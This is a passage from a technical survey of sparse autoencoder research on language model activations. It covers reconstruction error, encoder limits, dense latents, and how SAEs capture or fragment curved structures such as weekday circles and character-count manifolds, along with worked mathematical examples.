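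These differences all support the same conclusion, but the ones from the new SAEs are small and come from a single original SAE. The new SAE trained on the linear error missed more than half of that error's variance, whereas the original SAE missed about 31% of the activation's variance. If the linear error were mostly ordinary sparse features, we would expect an SAE trained only on it to capture more of its variance.

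The nonlinear part of the error also affects the model's performance, so researchers can't dismiss it as noise. Engels and colleagues replaced the activation with the reconstruction plus one part of the error, and measured how much of the lost performance this restored. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more from the linear part.

Engels and colleagues offer a tentative account of where the two parts come from. They suppose that an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense component, meaning anything that doesn't fit in a low-dimensional linear subspace. This could be noise or a nonlinear feature. The error then has three sources:

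- features that have no atom in the dictionary;
- the dense component, which a sparse code can't reproduce;
- error that the SAE introduces itself, through atoms that point slightly the wrong way or latents with the wrong values.

They suspect that the linear error is mostly absent features and the dense component, and that the nonlinear error is mostly introduced by the SAE. To test whether their method could tell the dense component from the introduced error, they built artificial activations from an SAE's own reconstructions, so that they knew every feature. They then added random noise either to these activations to imitate a dense component or to the SAE's output to imitate introduced error. The estimated size of the dense component correlated at 0.98 with the noise in the activations and 0.10 with the noise in the output. For the estimated introduced error, the correlations were 0.14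 and 0.90.

The same check failed on sums of 100,000 random directions. The unexplained variance should have stayed flat as they removed features from the reconstruction, but it curved even though they had added no noise. Their method may therefore depend on how a real SAE's atoms are arranged. The successful check was also easier than the real problem, because a regression on the activation cannot predict random noise but may partly predict a real encoder's errors, which depend on the activation.

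### Is the encoder too weak?

If the SAE introduces most of the nonlinear error, a better encoder might remove it. An ordinary encoder computes the code in one step. Sparse coding, an older method, searches for the best code separately for each activation, which takes far more computation. The amortisation gap is the amount by which the encoder's codes fall short of the best sparse codes. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that this gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to find the best code for every activation.

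*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the gap can't be zero in general. The proof covers activations of M dimensions that store N features, where M is smaller than N and at most K features can be on together (K is at least 2). It assumes that the feature directions are spread out well enough for a thorough search to recover the true code. Even then, an encoder made of one matrix and a ReLU can't recover every possible code exactly.

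The proof is by contradiction. Suppose such an encoder exists and receives N inputs, each with a different single feature on. Its outputs before the ReLU form the rows of an N × N table. Each diagonal entry must equal the strength of the feature that is on. Every other entry must be zero or negative, so that the ReLU outputs zero.

When features i and j are both on, the output before the ReLU is the sum of rows i and j, because the matrix is linear. The entry for feature i must still equal its strength, which row i already supplies, so row j must contribute zero there. The same argument applies to every pair, so all the entries off the diagonal are zero. A matrix with nonzero entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has rank N. But all the inputs pass through an activation with only M dimensions, so the rank can't be more than M, which is smaller than N.

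Suppose three features lie in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart, and the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction. If only feature 1 is on, with strength 1, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU correctly gives (1, 0, 0). If features 1 and 2 are both on, each with strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0) when it should be (1, 1, 0). Doubling the encoder's weights would correct this code, but a feature that is on alone would then come out with strength 2 instead of 1.

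The theorem is about exact recovery in the worst case, in one pass, so it doesn't give the size of the gap on typical activations. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge earlier proofs that simple encoders can recover most codes with high probability under suitable assumptions. They didn't test TopK or JumpReLU SAEs, so other experiments are needed to show how large the gap is in those designs.

In their own experiments, stronger encoders gave moderate gains. On synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three active at a time, they gave each method the true dictionary and compared its codes with the true ones. Codes from an encoder with a hidden layer had a nearly 10% higher correlation with the true codes than the ordinary encoder's. Sparse coding, which optimises the code separately for each input, did best. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding recovered the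 codes more than 10% better than an SAE did.

They then trained three methods on the activations at layer 9 of GPT-2 small, each with 16,896 latents:

| Method | Normalised squared error | Average active latents |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with an ordinary encoder | 0.061 | 35.7 |
| Encoder with a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 |
| Sparse coding | 0.070 | 18.6 |

The hidden layer cut the error by about 10% and used fewer latents. The figures for sparse coding are harder to interpret. None of its latents were exactly zero, so O'Neill and colleagues counted only those above a tiny threshold, and they suspect they hadn't tuned the method well.

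Engels and colleagues tested a stronger encoder more directly. They kept the atoms of the Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, but replaced the encoder's code for each activation with one from gradient pursuit, an algorithm that adds atoms one at a time and adjusts their values after each addition. They let the algorithm use exactly as many active latents as the original encoder had used. The total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, and the nonlinear FVU stayed almost the same. The researchers suspect that the algorithm mainly corrected easy errors such as shrinkage.

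This is fairly strong evidence that encoder weakness explains little of the nonlinear error in these SAEs. It isn't conclusive, because gradient pursuit is greedy and may miss the best combination of atoms, and because the atoms had adapted to the original encoder during training. O'Neill and colleagues trained the encoder and the dictionary together, which may be one reason their gain was larger. They didn't split the error into linear and nonlinear parts, so we don't know whether training a dictionary with a stronger encoder from the start would lower the floor.

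The result also suggests that, if the SAE introduces the nonlinear error, more of that error comes from the atoms than from wrong latent values. Gradient pursuit should have corrected wrong latent values easily.

Another possible source is the limit on active latents, which can make the error a nonlinear function of the activation even when the features are linear, the dictionary is correct and the encoder makes the best choice. Suppose an SAE has two perfect atoms, one along each axis of a plane, but can use only one at a time. Its error is smallest when it keeps the larger coordinate. For the activation (3, 1) the error is then (0, 1), and for (1, 4) it is (1, 0). If the error were linear, the error for their sum, (4, 5), would be (1, 1), but it is (4, 0).

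This explanation fits the finding that nonlinear FVU falls when more latents are active, and it would explain why a better search made so little difference. Engels and colleagues didn't separate it from the other possible sources of error. If it is the main source, the floor comes from the SAE's form at a given sparsity, and training a better encoder won't remove it.

One argument against making encoders stronger is that the extra latents could describe structure that the model never uses. If only a long search can find a feature in an activation, the model's next layer may not be able to find it either. Shi and colleagues attribute this argument to Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who designed one of the SAE variants, and note that they left it untested. O'Neill and colleagues reply that many layers of computation have shaped each activation, so a one-step encoder is too restrictive. When they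 had GPT-4o label 500 latents from each method, the labels for the encoder with a hidden layer had a median score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for the ordinary SAE. That answers the worry that stronger encoders produce unreadable latents, but it doesn't show that the model uses those latents.

### Components that are always on

An SAE is poorly suited to representing components that are present on most tokens, because each one takes up an active latent nearly every time. Many SAEs have such dense latents anyway. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) defines them as latents active on more than 10% of tokens. It examines whether they are a side effect of training or reflect something in the model.

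"Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs" took an SAE at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. In a control that removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before. The result was the same for two dictionary sizes, and training for longer didn't reduce the number of dense latents. So something in the activations themselves must produce them.

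Most of the densest latents come in pairs with nearly opposite atoms. A latent can't be negative, so an SAE needs two to cover both directions along a line. Each pair seems to describe one quantity that varies across most of the text.

Sun and colleagues identified the quantity for some pairs. Some track how far the token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. Others promote words that begin with a particular letter. One pair near the model's output affects how uncertain the model's predictions are. Removing that pair's direction changed the uncertainty, but most of this effect disappeared when they froze the normalisation step that rescales the activation.

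Another group of latents in the middle layers appears to change meaning from text to text. In one passage, a pair of these latents seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for its buyer, and in another it seemed to separate healthcare from a press conference. To test this, Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one latent of a pair and asked a language model to judge which of the two the resulting text fitted better. The judge found 2 to 5% of cases unclear when it saw examples of the latents from the same passage, and 53 to 80% when the examples came from other passages. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that these latents have a constant but very abstract meaning. If the meaning does change, no fixed label can describe such a latent, however well the SAE reconstructs the activations.

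These results are good evidence that activations contain meaningful components that aren't sparse. They are indirect evidence about the error, because an SAE that has a latent for a component has already captured it. An SAE with 60 active latents has room for only a limited number of always-on directions, and any others would end up in the error. But a component confined to a few fixed directions is usually a linear function of the activation, so most of it should appear as linear error. Such components could help explain the 0.03 of linear error that seems to remain at any width, but not much of the larger nonlinear error.

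Dense noise spread over many directions could also explain the constant. Shi and colleagues cite a control experiment in which Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on random Gaussian data with as many dimensions as GPT-2 small's activations. According to the fitted exponents, doubling the dictionary cut the error by about 3% on the random data and about 16% on the real activations. If activations contain a component like the random data, widening the dictionary would hardly reduce the error from it, just as widening doesn't reduce the constant. The experiment doesn't show that activations contain such a component.

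Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a side channel, a few extra numbers per token that represent dense directions without counting towards the limit on active latents. Delisle and Tan tried a side channel for one direction, the first principal component, and it barely reduced the content error in Gemma-2-9B. However, they tested it at layer 3, and a channel for one direction is a weak test of whether a channel for several would help.

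### Interactions between features

An SAE adds its atoms together, so it has no special way to represent what a combination of features means. Claflin (2026) argues in *Feature Integration Spaces* that this is why SAEs miss so much. "Surprise" with "birthday" suggests joy, while "surprise" with "diagnosis" suggests anxiety, and neither meaning is the sum of the two words' meanings. On this view, an activation encodes both which features are present and how they combine, and SAEs capture only the first well.

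Claflin trained a TopK SAE with 50,000 latents on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, an open language model, and then trained a second network to predict the SAE's error from its latents. The second network adds a linear term, in which each latent contributes a fixed vector, to a nonlinear term built from products of pairs of latents. The two terms together cut the error by 23.4%. When Claflin trained the SAE and the second network at the same time, the error was 41.3% lower than an ordinary SAE's.

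Most of this improvement has nothing to do with interactions. In the version with separate training, the linear term supplied 95.5% of the correction and the products 4.5%. As Claflin writes the linear term, the SAE's decoder could absorb it completely:

(z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …) + (z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …) = z₁(a₁ + w₁) + z₂(a₂ + w₂) + …

The right-hand side is an ordinary SAE decoder with different atoms. A gain from this term therefore suggests that the original atoms were not the best ones for those latents, which is a technical loss. Claflin limited the SAE to its 250 largest latents in this comparison and trained on only 5 million tokens, so its atoms could probably have been improved. Claflin also accepts that a much larger SAE might learn some of what the linear term captures.

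Claflin also measured how far the predicted probabilities moved when the reconstruction replaced the activation, and the results support the same conclusion. In the jointly trained version, the linear term alone reduced this shift by 50.9%, the products alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%. Adding the products to the linear term therefore improved the reduction by only one percentage point. The products used only 3% of the parameters, so they may still be an efficient way to get a small gain.

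Claflin also looked for interactions in the model's behaviour. He trained another SAE on the network that combines the latents, and picked the latent that responded most strongly to differences between formal and casual text and between emotional and neutral text. Setting this latent to different values changed the model's preference for certain words in a way that depended on the combination of formality and emotion, not just on each separately (p = 0.027). This is weak support for a general claim, since it comes from one latent chosen out of 7,500, in one layer of one model. Nobody could interpret the latent, and the tokens that activated such latents most were punctuation and words like "that".

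Interactions between features may still account for some of the nonlinear error. Claflin tested only one simple kind of interaction, products of pairs, and he didn't separate the nonlinear error from the rest, as Engels and colleagues did. Engels and colleagues looked for the source of the error in earlier parts of the model. The activation at layer 20 is the sum of the activation from the layer before and the outputs of two components, so they tried to predict the error at layer 20 from SAE reconstructions of these three inputs. Each reconstruction predicted between 4 and 14% of the nonlinear error, and 6 to 10% of the total error. The reconstruction at layer 20 predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this is partly circular, because the nonlinear error is defined as the activation minus that reconstruction and a linear term.

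## What happens to curved and multi-dimensional structures?

The part of an activation that an SAE reconstructs can still be hard to interpret, because some concepts are not single directions. For example, language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which an SAE has to reconstruct by combining single directions. The reconstruction may preserve the circle even when no one could recognize it from the SAE's feature activations.

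### Circles of days and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) counts a feature as multi-dimensional only if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into two features that are statistically independent, or into two that are never active together. Two numbers that describe the same thing don't necessarily meet this standard. Latitude and longitude, for example, might be two separate one-dimensional features that both apply to places. A circle passes this test because, however you turn the axes, knowing one coordinate of a point on the circle leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the coordinates are never independent.

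Engels and colleagues used SAEs to search for multi-dimensional features. They grouped atoms that point in similar directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the groups for days, months and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle with the dates in order. Mistral 7B, another open model, had circles for days and months. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score for how hard they are to split. The researchers found few other interpretable shapes, and they don't know whether such shapes are rare or their method missed them.

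A circle in a plot doesn't prove that the model uses it. GPT-2 has the circles but can't do calendar arithmetic. It completed prompts like "Two days from Monday is" correctly in 8 of 49 cases, which is about chance. Mistral 7B got 31 of the 49 right, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months, so the researchers tested whether its answers depend on the circle. They fitted a circle to the activations on the word for the day, moved the activation to the point for a different day, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this pushed the model towards the answer for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation. Tests with points inside and outside the circle suggest that Mistral uses the angle to identify the day.

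The SAE preserved the plane of the circle well enough for the same test to work. At layer 8, editing the plane spanned by the SAE's atoms made the model prefer the new answer by 2.01 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities), compared with 2.58 for the plane fitted directly. Both planes were found at layer 8. When edited at layer 6 instead, the SAE's plane still produced a preference of 2.32 logits, while the fitted plane had almost no effect.

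### A curve that counts characters

A more complicated shape appears when a model tracks its position in a line of text. In text with a fixed line width, a break comes before any word that wouldn't fit. To predict the breaks, a model has to count characters, although its input is only a list of token numbers. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

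The model's average activations for each count from 1 to 150 characters lie along a curve that twists through several dimensions, six of which contain 95% of the variance. Someone who used only linear regression would miss the curve, because a regression predicts the count from the activation with an R² of 0.985, which looks like good evidence that the model stores the count along a single line.

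The curve has two advantages over a straight line. It can keep 150 counts distinct without the enormous values a straight line would need at its far end. It also lets the model compare two counts by rotating one curve onto another. Certain attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rotate the curve for the current position so that it lines up with the curve for the line width, shifted by a few characters. A close match means the line of text is nearly full.

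Gurnee and colleagues deleted the curve's subspace from an early layer, which had a large effect on the model's loss only where the next token was a line break. Then they took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replaced the six-dimensional part of the activation with its average at other character counts. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

The search for the curve started from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that describes several layers with one code. Ten of its latents cover the curve. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and two or three are active at any point. Their reconstruction follows the curve closely, with slight kinks near the atoms.

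So the dictionary had lost little of the curve, but the curve was hard to recognise from the latents. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't tell what the latents did from the texts that activated them, and learned this only by testing them on artificial text with known line widths. They call the extra effort of understanding one curve as many separate pieces a "complexity tax". T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* describes similar latents in SAEs for open models and finds that automatic labels often miss their role in counting.

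### What a perfect list of labels would leave out

Some interpretability researchers argue that even perfect reconstruction and perfect labels would leave something unexplained. If you had both, you could give a colleague every label and every latent value, but not the atoms, and ask them to rebuild the activation space. If superposition fully explained that space, your colleague could use any set of nearly orthogonal directions as the atoms.

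In the rebuilt space, the same features are active on the same text. But Monday is no closer to Tuesday than to Friday, and the curve that an attention head rotates to compare counts is gone. The positions of the atoms contained information that the model uses and the labels omit.

You could also provide the atoms, but a matrix with millions of entries is no more of an explanation than the model's own weights. The missing information is the angles between atoms, which fix the whole arrangement except for an overall rotation. A table of all the angles is still unreadable until somebody notices that the seven atoms for the days of the week form a ring. Superposition explains why atoms overlap slightly, but not why Monday's atom overlaps with Tuesday's in particular.

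This argument doesn't show that every pattern among the atoms matters. Text has its own structure, and an SAE may pick up patterns that the model never uses. The cases of days and character counts are convincing because of the causal tests.

### A circle by hand

Take a circle of radius one around the origin, with points spread evenly along it. Place n atoms at equal angles and allow one active latent at a time. If a point is at an angle t from the nearest atom, the best latent value is cos t and the squared error is sin² t. Averaging over the atom's share of the circle, from −π/n to π/n, gives

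mean squared error = 1/2 − (n/4π) · sin(2π/n)

Seven atoms, one for each day of the week, leave an error of 0.064, and 28 atoms leave 0.004. The circle's variance is 1, so these errors are also the fractions of variance unexplained (FVU), and the 28 atoms explain 99.6% of the variance.

With two active latents, three atoms at 120 degrees to one another can reconstruct the circle exactly. Every point on the circle lies on an atom or between two atoms, and some positive combination of those two equals it. Halfway between them, both latents have the value 1. An ordinary encoder can't compute all the right values in one step, for the reason given in O'Neill and colleagues' proof. It can if there are four atoms, two pointing in opposite directions along each axis, because the latents are then the positive and negative parts of the two coordinates.

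Now compare distances in the code that uses 28 atoms one at a time. Take two points on either side of the boundary between two atoms' regions, so close together that they are practically the same point. Each activates a different latent with a value of 0.99, so the distance between their codes is

√(0.99² + 0.99²) ≈ 1.4

Two points on opposite sides of the circle also activate different latents. If those points lie at boundaries too, their codes are the same 1.4 apart. Someone looking only at the code would see 28 unrelated latents and no sign of a ring.

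The reconstructions keep the distances. Let x and y be two activations with errors e and f, neither longer than ε. Then

x̂ − ŷ = (x − y) − (e − f), so

| ‖x̂ − ŷ‖ − ‖x − y‖ | ≤ ‖e − f‖ ≤ ‖e‖ + ‖f‖ ≤ 2ε

With 28 atoms, the largest error is 0.112, so the distance between two points can be wrong by at most 0.224. The two points at the boundary come close to this limit, because their reconstructions are 0.22 apart.

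This guarantee is only useful if ε is small compared with the size of the shape, and we can't tell whether it is from FVU. An SAE that misses 15% of the variance has a typical error of about 39% of an activation's typical distance from the mean. A circle of weekdays could easily be smaller than that, in which case the SAE could lose the circle and still score well overall.

Letting neighbouring latents overlap removes the jump at the boundary. In the code with four atoms, when a point crosses an axis, one latent falls smoothly to zero and another rises from zero, so nearby points get similar codes. The ten counting latents in Haiku overlap in much the same way.

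### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied which of these solutions SAEs find in practice. They treat an activation as a sum of points from a few shapes:

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

Here m₁ is a position on the first shape, such as Tuesday on the circle of weekdays, and f₁ places that position in activation space. Bhalla and colleagues call this model an additive mixture of manifolds. If every shape is a ray from the origin, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. They use it to define what it would mean for an SAE to capture a shape, without claiming that language models follow it exactly. They distinguish three outcomes.

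| Outcome | Atoms for the whole shape | Active latents at one point | How the latents occur together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | About as many as the dimensions the shape spans | The same small group everywhere | All active together |
| Shattering | Many | One or a few, different in each region | They exclude one another |
| Dilution | Many | A redundant group that changes gradually along the shape | Some together, some not |

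The table lists the dimension of the flat space that contains each shape, so a circle has two dimensions and a helix has three. The code that covers a circle with 28 atoms, using one at a time, is an example of shattering.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that compact capture is possible under certain conditions. Suppose that a shape lies in a k-dimensional flat space, that k of the SAE's atoms span exactly this space, and that the dictionary's mutual coherence (the largest absolute cosine between any two of its atoms) is below 1/(2k − 1). If the SAE reconstructs every point on the shape to within λ, an idealised search over its atoms captures the shape with those k atoms alone, with an error of order λ.

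The proof relies on older results about sparse codes. When the atoms overlap this little, any code that comes within λ of the point puts only a small total value, proportional to λ, on atoms outside the group of k. Each atom has length one, so dropping the outside atoms adds at most this total to the error.

These conditions rule out tiling. For a circle, k is 2, so any two atoms in the dictionary must have a cosine similarity below 1/3, but seven evenly spaced atoms on a circle have a cosine similarity of 0.62 with their neighbours. The theorem therefore shows what a suitable dictionary would allow, but not whether training finds one. The idealised search can also use negative values, which SAE latents can't take. With only positive values, two atoms can only reconstruct points in the wedge between them, so a circle around the origin needs at least three.

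The paper's appendix also has an impossibility result, but for a different kind of autoencoder, whose atoms are landmark points. Its latent values are positive and add up to one, so each reconstruction is a weighted average of those points. Suppose that weekdays and months lie on two circles of radius one, in perpendicular planes, and that a text mentions both. Any landmark close to the data then combines a weekday and a month. The month part has a length of about one, so the landmark is at least about one unit away from the circle of weekdays.

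More generally, if the second shape never comes closer than δ to the origin, and the landmarks lie within ε of the data, every landmark is at least δ − ε away from the first shape. Landmarks therefore have to cover combinations of the two shapes. Covering every pair of day and month takes 84 landmarks, while separate atoms for the days and months number 19. An ordinary SAE doesn't have to cover combinations, because it adds atoms together and can use the same weekday atoms with any month. The result also applies only to individual landmarks, so averaging the landmarks for Monday over all the months could still recover Monday's position.

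### What trained SAEs do

To find out which outcome training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 known shapes, six versions each of circles, spheres, doughnuts, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. Each activation had 128 dimensions and was the sum of points from four randomly chosen shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these activations, varying the limit on active latents from 3 to 25. For each shape, they selected atoms one by one and measured how much of the shape's contribution the selected atoms reproduced on their own.

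A small group of atoms represented each shape best when the limit was about four active latents. With a lower limit, unrelated groups of atoms split each shape. With a high limit, dilution occurred, meaning that many redundant atoms were active at each point.

The peak at four active latents is odd. Every activation contains four shapes, so that limit allows an average of one active latent per shape, but every shape except a line segment spans at least two dimensions. An SAE at that limit therefore can't have used a full spanning group for every shape at once. The test was also easier than a language model in one way, because the shapes hardly have to share dimensions. If a segment takes one dimension, the 48 shapes need 126 in total, and the space has 128.

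Bhalla and colleagues examined activations from layer 19 of a real model, Llama-3.1-8B, for nine concepts, including colours, temperatures, ages, days, years and formality. The activations formed recognisable shapes, such as a line for temperature and a helix for years. Moving an activation along one of these shapes smoothly changed the model's output, such as the words it used to describe the temperature.

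They then trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens: L1, TopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, and BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents but lets the number vary between tokens. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and most of the SAEs had 64 to 256 active. On average across shapes and SAE types, the reconstruction of a shape kept improving well after the number of selected atoms exceeded the number of dimensions the shape spans, which means the SAEs had diluted the shapes.

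Individual latents covered particular regions. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, where most of the researchers work, gives the example of temperature, where one latent responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had latents for the decade and latents for the last digit, which were active once every ten years. Decades and last digits are useful concepts in their own right, so this is not clearly a failure, but somebody who saw only those latents wouldn't learn that the years form a helix.

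The atoms of different SAEs matched poorly, but their codes for points on the same shape were strongly aligned. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that separate training runs may find different atoms because there are many ways to divide up a curve. This can't be the only reason, since Delisle and Tan traced much of the disagreement among the most important latents to the first principal component, which is a single direction.

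### Did these SAEs reconstruct well enough?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that SAEs preserve shapes and only scatter them. Their argument depends on good reconstruction, so they analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, as 16 of the 25 they list did. Massive activations on first tokens can inflate that score, and Bhalla and colleagues don't say whether they excluded those tokens. They did divide all activations by the average length, but that doesn't shrink the massive ones relative to the rest.

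Extreme inflation is unlikely. If one component had held 97% of the variance, as Delisle and Tan found for this model, an SAE that reproduced only that component would have scored 97%. All but one of the listed SAEs scored between 84 and 89%. The training sequences were also 4,096 tokens long, so first tokens were rare. Moderate inflation is harder to rule out. If massive activations made up half the variance and the SAE reproduced them perfectly, a total FVU of 0.15 would mean the SAE missed 30% of the remaining variance, which is close to the lower end of the range Delisle and Tan measured for Llama Scope.

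These SAEs also seem to have had room to improve. Raising the limit of the smaller TopK SAE from 64 to 256 active latents only increased the variance explained from 85.2% to 86.2%, and doubling the number of latents lowered it slightly. Both changes reduce the error in Gao and colleagues' scaling law, so better training might reduce some of the dilution.

The measurements of the shapes themselves used the last token of each prompt, so first tokens can't have distorted those results. The evidence that SAEs spread shapes over many latents is therefore stronger than the evidence that the shapes survive intact.

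### Finding the groups again

If a shape survives in pieces, a researcher can try to work out which latents belong together. Counting how often two latents are active at the same time is not enough, because the topics they represent may simply occur in the same texts, or one latent may be active almost everywhere. Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It treats each latent as a switch sᵢ, which is +1 when the latent is active and −1 when it is not, and gives each pattern of switches a probability proportional to

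exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

The first sum runs over all pairs of latents and the second over single latents. hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly latents i and j depend on each other after accounting for all the others. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other. Both signs are evidence of a shared shape, since the latents of a shattered circle belong together even though they are never active at once. The method therefore groups latents with strong couplings of either sign and then checks whether the codes of each group lie in only a few dimensions.

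On the artificial data, the groups matched the true shapes best with about 8 to 16 active latents. On a BatchTopK SAE for Llama, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a shape for the uncertainty of scientific measurements, which nobody had looked for.

One comparison tested five measures of how closely latents are related. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure of co-activation separated colours, days and temperatures most cleanly, while the cosine between atoms failed to separate them. But the comparison used only three latents per concept, and Engels and colleagues found their circles using cosine to group atoms, so these results don't show which measure is better in general.

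Bhalla and colleagues call the recovery unreliable. Some latents respond to several concepts, which blurs the boundaries between groups. Recovery is hardest with dilution, the outcome they observed in Llama, because the couplings within one shape have mixed signs. Goodfire doesn't consider this kind of repair the most efficient approach and is working on new architectures designed to find shapes directly.

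### Can a curve use up the dictionary?

Tiling could also cause an SAE to miss unrelated concepts if it uses up latents on ever finer divisions of a common shape. Four atoms can reconstruct a circle exactly, but adding more slightly lowers the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the latent values. That sum averages 1.27 in the exact code with four atoms, 1.05 with eight evenly spaced atoms and two active, and 1.006 with 24. When Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained L1 SAEs on a circle in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, the loss kept falling gradually until the circle had taken up dozens of latents.

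They turned the question into a problem of dividing up a budget. Let pᵢ be how often feature i occurs, and let Lᵢ(nᵢ) be the loss on that feature when the SAE assigns nᵢ latents to it. If each latent serves only one feature and the features don't overlap, the total loss is

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

and training should distribute the N available latents so that this sum is as small as possible. A feature that is a single direction, either on or off, needs one latent and gains nothing from a second. A manifold may go on gaining, with a loss that falls as n^(−β).

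Suppose that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)). When a common manifold already has n latents, one more reduces the loss by an amount proportional to n^(−(1+β)). Spending that latent on the i-th feature instead reduces the loss by an amount proportional to i^(−(1+α)). The best allocation works down the list of features until the two gains are equal, which happens when i is proportional to

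n^((1+β)/(1+α))

If β is smaller than α, this power is below one, and the number of features the SAE finds grows more slowly than the number of latents. In one simulation with α = 0.5 and a much smaller β, the SAE used nearly all of its 100 million latents on a single common manifold and found only 3 million features.

A simple curve shouldn't keep absorbing latents indefinitely. With one active latent, the circle's error falls roughly as n^(−2), so β is 2 and extra latents soon stop being worthwhile. On a shape with D intrinsic dimensions, the width of a tile shrinks only as n^(−1/D), so the squared error falls as n^(−2/D) and β is 2/D. By this reasoning, with α = 0.5, only shapes with more than four intrinsic dimensions would absorb latents without limit.

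Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs have this problem, because nobody knows the true values of α and β. One reason for optimism is that, in their experiments, the SAEs didn't tile an artificial shape whose points varied in distance from the origin, and the loss levelled off early. The circles of days and months in GPT-2 seem to vary in this way too. Engels and colleagues describe them as closer to cones, with the distance from the tip measuring intensity.

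Gurnee and colleagues provide some evidence from a real model. Their larger dictionaries divided the character count into ranges very similar to those of the smaller ones, instead of dividing it more finely. However, a few latents covered the same range of counts but responded to different line widths.

### Latents that match a shape

Another option is to change what a latent can represent. Bilinear autoencoders do this by building their latents from products of the activation's entries (Dooms and Gauderis, *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, 2025). *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) explains why this suits curved shapes.

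An ordinary latent is active when the dot product w·x exceeds some threshold, which is true on one side of a flat boundary. Adding two such dot products only gives another flat boundary at a different angle. The simplest bilinear latent has the value (w·x)², and adding two of these gives something new:

z = (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)²

If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular unit vectors in the plane of the weekday circle, and the circle has radius one, z equals 1 for every day of the week. It is close to zero for activations with almost no component in that plane. A single latent can therefore detect weekdays in general, and projecting the activation onto w₁ and w₂ shows which day it is. Subtracting one square from the other gives a latent that responds to one direction but not the other. Dooms and colleagues let each latent combine a few squares from a shared collection, and training determines which ones.

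The drawback is that the autoencoder can't distinguish an activation x from its opposite, −x, because the decoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of entries, and these products are the same for both. This can also be useful, because one bilinear latent can replace two opposite SAE latents, like the dense pairs that Sun and colleagues found.

Dooms and colleagues report that multi-dimensional shapes are common in language models, and that latents which combine several squares consistently improve reconstruction. In Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, for example, one latent responds to years, and the activations form a clear structure in the few dimensions it picks out. Versions of the autoencoder with different constraints recovered the same subspace, although their dictionaries had no entries in common. The reported reconstruction error is for products of activation entries, so it can't be compared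 directly with the FVU of an ordinary SAE.

A quadratic latent also can't fit every shape, because its boundaries are simple surfaces such as ellipsoids. These fit a circle much better than a curve that twists through six dimensions. One latent could identify the six-dimensional space that contains Haiku's character-count curve, but a researcher would still have to find the curve inside it.

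## Which design assumptions decide what is lost, and can they be changed?

An SAE can misplace information even when every feature is a single direction and the reconstruction is perfect. Training favours codes that reconstruct activations accurately with few latents, but the code that does this best may not match the model's features. Whether it does depends on whether one feature implies another, whether features tend to occur together, which regions of activation space they occupy, and how long they last in a text. The standard SAE design includes a simplifying assumption about each of these.

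### When one feature implies another

Suppose a model stores "animal" along a unit vector u, and what distinguishes elephants from other animals along a perpendicular unit vector v. The activation is then u + v for an elephant and u for any other animal. Suppose also that 5% of tokens are about elephants and 15% are about other animals.

With u and v as its atoms, an SAE needs two latents for an elephant and one for any other animal, so the expected L0 from these latents is

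0.05 × 2 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.25

If we replace the atom v with u + v, a single latent reproduces the elephant exactly, so the "animal" latent can stay off and the expected L0 falls to 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20. The reconstruction is perfect with either atom, but the "animal" latent now misses elephants, which are 0.05/0.20, or a quarter, of all animals. Somebody who checked the texts that activate it would see only animals and would have no reason to suspect that any were missing.

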